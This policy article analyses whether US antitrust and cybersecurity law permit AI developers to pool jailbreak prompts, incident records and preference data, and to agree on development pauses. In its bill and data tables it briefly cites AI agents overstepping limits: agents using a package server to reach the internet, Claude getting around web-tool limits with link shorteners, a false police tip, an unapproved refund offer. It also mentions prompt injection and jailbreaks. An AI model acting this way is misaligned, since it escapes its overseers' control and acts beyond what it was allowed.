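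It is also unclear who would run an AI-ISAC. The cybersecurity agency has the most experience with such exchanges, but the White House left it out of its AI task force. Geller reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) that experts warned this could hamper work with infrastructure operators. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) describes a report that recommends making the agency responsible for protecting AI companies as well.

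### Is a jailbreak a threat indicator?

Daniel told Roll Call that the Act's definitions could arguably cover much of what AI companies need to share, though he wants Congress to add terms for distillation and similar attacks. Just Security's writers, who helped develop the AI bill, say the Act doesn't cover the current AI risks. Which of them is closer to right depends on the record:

| AI record | Closest term in the Act | How well it fits |
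|---|---|---|
| Hidden text on a web page that makes an AI agent forward its user's email | Method of exploiting a vulnerability | Well |
| Warning that agents in a test are using a package server to reach the internet | Security vulnerability | Well |
| Accounts and network addresses of a suspected copier | Signs of an attacker gathering technical information | Arguably |
| Prompt that gets a model to give dangerous chemistry advice | Method of defeating a security control | Doubtfully |
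| Refusal examples written to fix one known attack | Defensive measure | Doubtfully |
| Record of an agent's unapproved refund offer, with no attacker involved | None | Poorly |
| General preference data | None | Not at all |

A prompt that tricks a model into explaining how to make a poison may not count as a threat under the Act, which defines a threat as something that could harm a computer system or the information on it. The prompt could endanger other people without damaging the developer's computers or taking information from them. The Act also excludes actions that only break a consumer service's terms of use, and a lawyer could describe many jailbreaks that way. This is a reading of the Act's wording, and a court might disagree.

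In other respects an attack prompt resembles an indicator. It is technical, describes a method of attack and reveals little about a company's prices or plans. The recipient can also try it immediately. But the developer can use a prompt only as a starting point for training and can't block it the way a firewall blocks a hostile server's address. Sharing a log that includes model replies also exposes more of the sender's own product than sharing a server's address, which mostly describes the attacker.

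Preference data doesn't describe attacks, and a rival could use it to improve its own product on almost any subject. Data prepared for an unreleased model might even reveal plans for future competition, which the Act specifically excludes from protection. If competitors also agreed to train on the same judgments, they would be partly agreeing on what their products will and won't do. The antitrust agencies' reasoning in 2014 depended on the difference between technical warnings and commercially sensitive information, and preference data is largely commercially sensitive. Exchanging it might still be legal, but the companies would have to defend the exchange on its merits.

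Even a broader law might not persuade companies to share data. Sharing a hostile server's address costs almost nothing, yet even with full legal protection, one contributor supplied most of the indicators in the government's exchange in 2024. Companies would need a much stronger reason than protection from lawsuits to share something as expensive as preference data.

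## The 2026 dispute over an antitrust exemption for AI developers

The 2015 law does not cover preference data, so AI developers that pooled it would have to defend the exchange under ordinary antitrust law. In July 2026 four members of Congress introduced a bill that would protect some exchanges of safety data. AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Public debate has tended to treat the two proposals as one, although antitrust law is much more lenient about exchanging data than about agreeing to slow down.

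### What section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But a few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without this weighing. If two bakeries agree on the price of bread, or agree to bake fewer loaves, a court won't ask whether they had a good reason.

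Section 1 covers only agreements, so a company that decides on its own to publish its refusal examples or delay a model doesn't violate it.

In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected safety as a defense for an agreement not to compete on price. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Court called this defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition serves the public, so competitors can't excuse an agreement by arguing that competition is too dangerous in their industry. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, expects courts to be similarly unreceptive to AI developers, but allows that a court might be more receptive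 to a monitored pause because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders.

The engineers' case is a much bigger problem for an agreed pause than for a data pool. If a pause makes people safer, it does so by having companies offer them less for a while, which is close to the argument the engineers lost. Companies that pool jailbreak prompts can argue instead that each of them gets a safer product for less money, and that a startup with few testers can compete with larger rivals. Those are benefits to competition, so a court can weigh them.

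### From published data to agreed pauses

No court appears to have ruled on any of these arrangements among AI developers, so the placements below are estimates.

| What the firms do | Likely treatment under section 1 | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One firm publishes a safety dataset | Not covered, because there is no agreement | None |
| Firms exchange attack prompts | Rule of reason, probably lawful | Small, if they leave out the models' replies |
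| Firms exchange incident records | Rule of reason, probably lawful | Records may reveal customers or unreleased products |
| Firms exchange refusal examples or preference data | Rule of reason, less certain | Each learns how the others' products will behave |
| Firms promise to train on the same refusals | Probably rule of reason, but hard to defend | Customers lose a choice |
| Firms agree to pause development | Possibly illegal per se | The agreement limits output |

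A pool becomes riskier once its members promise to use what they receive. If six companies exchange refusals about drug interactions and each decides how to use them, customers still have six different products. If the companies agree that all six models will decline such questions, competitors have jointly decided what to sell, and a user who wants an answer can't get one from any of them. An AI pool could avoid this by letting each member apply its own rules, as GIFCT does with its hashes.

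Agreed pauses can also be more or less binding. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others, which then stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with a common auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product. A formal agreement among all of them carries the most risk. The commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause work are also what a plaintiff needs to prove that an agreement exists.

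The notification in this scheme is a form of incident sharing, and the companies could keep it without the rest of the scheme. A developer can warn its competitors that a model has learned something dangerous even if nobody agrees to stop work.

OpenAI's charter shows how a promise to help a competitor can become a restraint of trade. The company promises to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before it does. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but the other project would presumably have to consent to the assistance. The two would then have an agreement under which one of them left the market. The promise may never matter, because the charter is so vague about when it applies.

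Even a modest legal risk can be expensive, because private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. If an illegal agreement made a subscription worth $2 a month less to each of 10 million customers for six months, they would lose $120 million and the companies would owe $360 million. State attorneys general can also sue.

### The protection companies already have

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason. It also limits damages to actual losses, which would be $120 million in the example. Its definition of a joint venture includes testing and the exchange of research information, so Felstead thinks a well-drafted safety collaboration could qualify. But the statute excludes agreements that restrict output, so it wouldn't cover a pause.

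Just Security's writers, who developed a legislative proposal through the Law Reform Institute, consider this statute unhelpful for most AI safety work. Companies have to notify the government of a formal venture, but an engineer who has just found a flaw wants to call a counterpart at another company that afternoon. This objection is fair for urgent warnings but much weaker for a pool of training data, which would need a detailed contract anyway. The Frontier Model Forum's members spent about a year on theirs.

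Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department says how it would apply antitrust law to a specific plan, or ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for an advisory opinion. These often take months, which again makes them too slow for emergencies but not for a standing pool. Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves AI companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Miller describes several routes with different degrees of protection and oversight.

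General guidance has become scarcer. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024, saying the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and didn't reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chair, voted against the withdrawal.

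By June 2026 the two agencies had opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines. Just Security lists several organizations that asked the agencies to address AI, including the research group RAND, the Law Reform Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which usually favors less regulation. The agencies don't appear to have issued anything yet. In mid-November antitrust experts were still saying guidance would be useful.

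A pool that operated in Europe would also have to comply with EU competition law, and an exemption from Congress wouldn't help it there. EU law prohibits agreements that restrict competition but excuses those that promote technical or economic progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary and enough competition remains. According to EU guidance that Felstead quotes, joint research is most likely to promote progress when the parties contribute "complementary skills, assets or activities". Developers could show this quite easily if each had found different attacks, but would struggle to if they pooled much the same refusals.

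### The July bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on July 23, 2026, with Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides. Senator Schiff's office (2026), in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, presented the bill mainly as a defense against foreign companies that copy American models. Google was the only frontier developer among the endorsers it listed.

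**Covered risks.** The bill applies to six risks:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an organization under its control, steals, copies or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to have a significant effect on security or public health.
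- AI substantially reduces the ability of those responsible for it to monitor, control or shut it down.
- AI improves the capabilities of AI autonomously, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the outcomes above.
- AI is vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or that benefits one of the four countries.

A risk counts even if the harm is only potential, and whether it arises during development, during testing or after release. Companies could therefore exchange reports of near misses and results from unreleased models. The list also fits jailbreaks better than the 2015 law, since a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent clearly relates to chemical weapons. A prompt that gets a model to give burglary advice is outside both laws.

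The exemption would let two or more organizations exchange "information or assistance" about a covered risk without telling anyone. Assistance expressly includes data and staff. Organizations could also agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI to reduce a covered risk, but they would first have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing, naming the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They wouldn't have to wait for approval. The department would have to keep the notice secret and could use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction.

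Members can exchange refusal examples without notifying the department. But if they also promised to train their models to decline the same requests, they would arguably be agreeing to limit how people use AI, and it would be safer to notify the department first.

Companies must act for the exclusive purpose of dealing with a covered risk. The bill defines this to mean that no more than "an insubstantial part" of the action serves other purposes, but it doesn't give a percentage. A pool of 10,000 examples would probably pass if a hundred of them were about politeness instead, and probably wouldn't if 4,000 were.

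**Internal controls.** A company that receives information must use it for a covered purpose and have reasonable controls to limit other uses. For training data, it might store the examples separately, restrict which staff can open them and log every training run that includes them. But it has little control over how the examples affect the model's other abilities. Training that makes a model better at recognizing a disguised weapons request may also make it better at reading chemistry papers. Since the bill requires only reasonable controls that limit other uses, this side effect needn't disqualify an exchange, but a court would have to decide how much of it is acceptable.

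**Burden of proof.** A company that relies on the exemption must prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose the exemption requires. This weakens the protection, because a plaintiff could still sue, and the company might have to hand over years of internal messages before a court decided its purpose. A careful developer would therefore record its reasons for each exchange at the time.

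**Exclusions.** The protection for exchanging information doesn't cover price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolizing, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information. The 2015 law also excludes exchanges of customer lists and plans for future competition, but the bill drops both exclusions. A practical reason to drop them is that companies can't warn each other about suspicious accounts without discussing customers, or about an unreleased model without revealing something of their plans. But dropping them also removes a safeguard, which would leave the exclusive-purpose requirement as the main protection against misuse.

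The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction against conduct that breaks antitrust law if the companies failed to prove their defense. The court could also stop a good-faith exchange if the attorney general showed that it was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. That might happen if, for example, several companies trained on the same faulty biology data and their models began to miss the same dangerous requests.

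The bill deals only with antitrust law. If an AI agent damaged a customer's business, sharing the incident record wouldn't protect the developer from the customer's lawsuit. Sharing the record also wouldn't pause the reporting deadlines in California or New York. Unlike the 2015 law, the bill doesn't require companies to remove irrelevant personal information before sharing.

### Three datasets under the bill

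| Dataset | Closest covered risk | Does the bill seem to cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of requests about biological weapons | Help with weapons | Probably |
| Logs of models evading oversight | Reduced ability to control AI | Yes, if the evasion is serious |
| Preference data on tone or bias | None | No |

Suppose developers pool 20,000 prompts about dangerous microbes. Half ask for help with weapons and are paired with refusals. The other half are legitimate questions with helpful answers, included so that the models don't learn to refuse all microbiology. The refusals fit the bill's exemption well because they are meant to prevent help with biological weapons. The helpful half is more doubtful because it also improves the product for scientists, which a plaintiff could call a substantial second purpose. The developers could reply that customers won't tolerate a safeguard that blocks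 ordinary biology, so the harmless examples are part of the safeguard. This seems right, but the developers would bear the burden of proof. They could avoid the question by pooling only the weapons prompts, which other evidence already favors.

The bill most clearly covers logs of models evading oversight, since its description of lost control expressly includes "unauthorized, deceptive, evasive, or malicious activity" by AI. It would very likely have covered a warning in June that OpenAI's agents were using a package server to exchange messages and reach the internet, even though no outsider was yet known to be affected. Its coverage of smaller evasions is less clear. Claude evaded a control when it used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool, but a court might not agree that this "substantially" reduced anyone's ability to oversee it. The false police tip fits the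 bill's description poorly because Claude's instructions hadn't ruled out submitting forms. The bill usually wouldn't cover an agent's unapproved refund offer either.

Ordinary preference data matches none of the six risks. An annotator might prefer the warmer of two letters telling an employee about a layoff, or the mortgage advice that makes fewer assumptions about an immigrant applicant. Biased advice can do harm, but Congress would be protecting only work on national security and loss of control. Companies could still share preference data if the exchange passed the rule of reason, and they could try to use the cooperative research statute.

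The companies would be wise to keep preference data about tone separate from the weapons data. A court might treat everything they exchanged under one contract as a single action, and a large collection of tone preferences could then mean that the whole pool no longer had an exclusive purpose.

### Amodei's essays and the labs' talks

Pressure for a slowdown had been growing since the summer. By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that week that he had discussed the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic had already said it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

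In mid-September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and more capable agents with the same faults as those that broke into Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
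- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination in the second step would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. In particular, he wrote that some safety conversations would require a narrow antitrust waiver, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

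Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. It isn't clear whether that work included exchanging safety data. The three companies were reportedly planning a joint standards body that month. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Elon Musk also responded favorably to Amodei's proposal.

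In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent fully autonomous self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. If Congress imposed a speed limit, companies that obeyed it would not be conspiring with anyone, so such a law would largely avoid the need for a waiver. In June, Felstead had called this kind of law the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

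Both essays contain less about pooling. Neither the three steps nor the five principles include exchanging training data. Amodei expects safety knowledge to spread mainly through publication, with companies adopting techniques that others publish and detailed risk analyses helping the public oversee the industry. This works well for methods, but nobody should publish a list of working jailbreaks. He does assume that companies should learn from one another's incidents, and he urged every developer to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. He also welcomed a new hotline for reporting incidents, but it connects the American and Chinese governments.

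Amodei also wants companies to compete on safety. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, so that those companies would copy them. A company has a commercial reason to develop practices that win recruits and customers, but also a reason to keep the data behind them private for a while. Competition on safety may therefore encourage companies to imitate one another's policies more than to share their records.

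The evaluators could be more useful for sharing safety information than anything else in the plan. If METR's staff worked inside several companies, they might see agents escape from a test at one and recognize the same weakness at another. If their contracts let them pass on warnings with the identifying details removed, they could act as a trusted intermediary and help the second company avoid repeating the first one's mistake.

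### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies violated section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They say the alleged slowdown makes their AI subscriptions less valuable, and they want triple damages and an injunction, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

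The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, not leaked documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer, Altman's response as acceptance and Lehane's remark as confirmation. They don't allege that the safety concerns are false, and they may not need to, because the engineers' society lost even though its concerns could have been sincere. They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, which American law generally protects even when competitors do it together.

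The companies can argue that saying similar things in public doesn't amount to an agreement. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the alleged agreement harmed competition and left customers with worse products, but nobody can directly observe how good a model would have been without the agreement. No ruling had been reported by early December.

As Stan describes it, the case concerns the pace of development, not the exchange of incident records or training data, but it could still discourage such exchanges. The plaintiffs use Amodei's remark about needing a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk. If that argument succeeds, lawyers will tell companies to ask fewer legal questions in public and to reveal less about what they share. Outsiders already know very little about the Frontier Model Forum's exchange.

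### The case for protection

Felstead and the Law Reform Institute both argue that legal uncertainty deters even collaborations the law would permit. A company that shares a warning bears the whole legal risk, while much of the benefit goes to its competitors and the public, so its lawyers have little reason to approve anything doubtful. Just Security adds that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns in off-the-record meetings, and that small companies can least afford a legal review. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), a longer treatment of the subject, reports that Anthropic had asked regulators what safety coordination they would permit.

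This is decent evidence that lawyers slow sharing, but it comes largely from companies that would benefit from an exemption. It is also easier for a company to blame antitrust law than to admit that it doesn't want to help a competitor. The Forum's six members signed their agreement without a new law, and some have since used it to compare evidence of copying. Uncertainty about antitrust law seems to have narrowed what they discuss without stopping them from sharing.

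The need for a new law is clearest when companies want to delay releases. Just Security gives the example of several American companies with equally capable new models. If one limits its model to trusted customers but another releases a similar model to everyone, foreign copiers can use the second. The first company loses business and the country gains hardly any time. Companies might also want to give the government 90 days instead of 30 to examine a model before release, but each would fear falling behind if it did so alone. An agreement would solve both problems, but it would also look very much like a limit on output.

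Neither Felstead nor the Law Reform Institute's writers want a general antitrust exemption for AI companies. Felstead proposes a narrow mechanism with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion, and suggests that Congress could extend the cooperative research statute to cover temporary, reviewable restrictions tied to specific dangers.

### The case against an exemption

The Trump administration called the companies' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360, meaning an attempt to protect themselves from competition. The concern is reasonable, because a slowdown tends to preserve companies' current positions. Karpf points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. He grants that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself.

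Hanley and Rao (2026) call the demand for an exemption "a ruse" in their Washington Monthly article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. But they also propose a way to structure AI safety talks in the meantime.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts about the issue in November. Most of those quoted in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and the most common view was that agency guidance would be enough. One warned of a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another argued that guidance is easier than a statute to change as technology changes. The same expert cited the engineers' case to argue that courts and agencies shouldn't weigh safety against competition at all, because that could lead to weighing many other social goals too.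 At least one respondent favored "an exemption or guidance" for any explicit coordination.

The Chamber doesn't give the number of respondents or name those it quotes, so its summary is a better guide to the range of expert opinion than to how common each view is. More importantly, the Chamber asked about companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. An expert who opposes an exemption for those agreements might not object to one for exchanging jailbreaks.

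### Separating data from delay

The administration's position suggests that exchanging information is less controversial than jointly slowing development. In April 2026 it promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, according to Just Security, and its later complaint was about a bid to slow development. The lawsuit is also about slowing development. The July bill, however, contains both requests, so a legislator who wants companies to share warnings about biological weapons also has to decide whether they may jointly delay their products.

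The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on September 17 that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. No such exemption seems to have become law.

Congress could pass only the clause on exchanging information. That would give up the help with coordinated releases that the Law Reform Institute's writers want, but remove the part that most resembles a cartel. The agencies could do something similar sooner by stating that they will judge good-faith exchanges of attack prompts and incident records by the rule of reason, while leaving agreed pauses to Congress. Such a statement wouldn't stop private lawsuits.

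A data pool can also shut out new competitors. If the six largest developers share thousands of attacks and refuse to admit a startup, the startup has to find those attacks itself, and its customers may conclude that only the big companies' models are safe. The bill wouldn't require a pool to admit anyone, although its protection for exchanging information doesn't cover boycotts. To avoid being accused of excluding competitors, a pool could publish its conditions for joining, base its fees on members' revenue, and let small companies contribute test results instead of new attacks.
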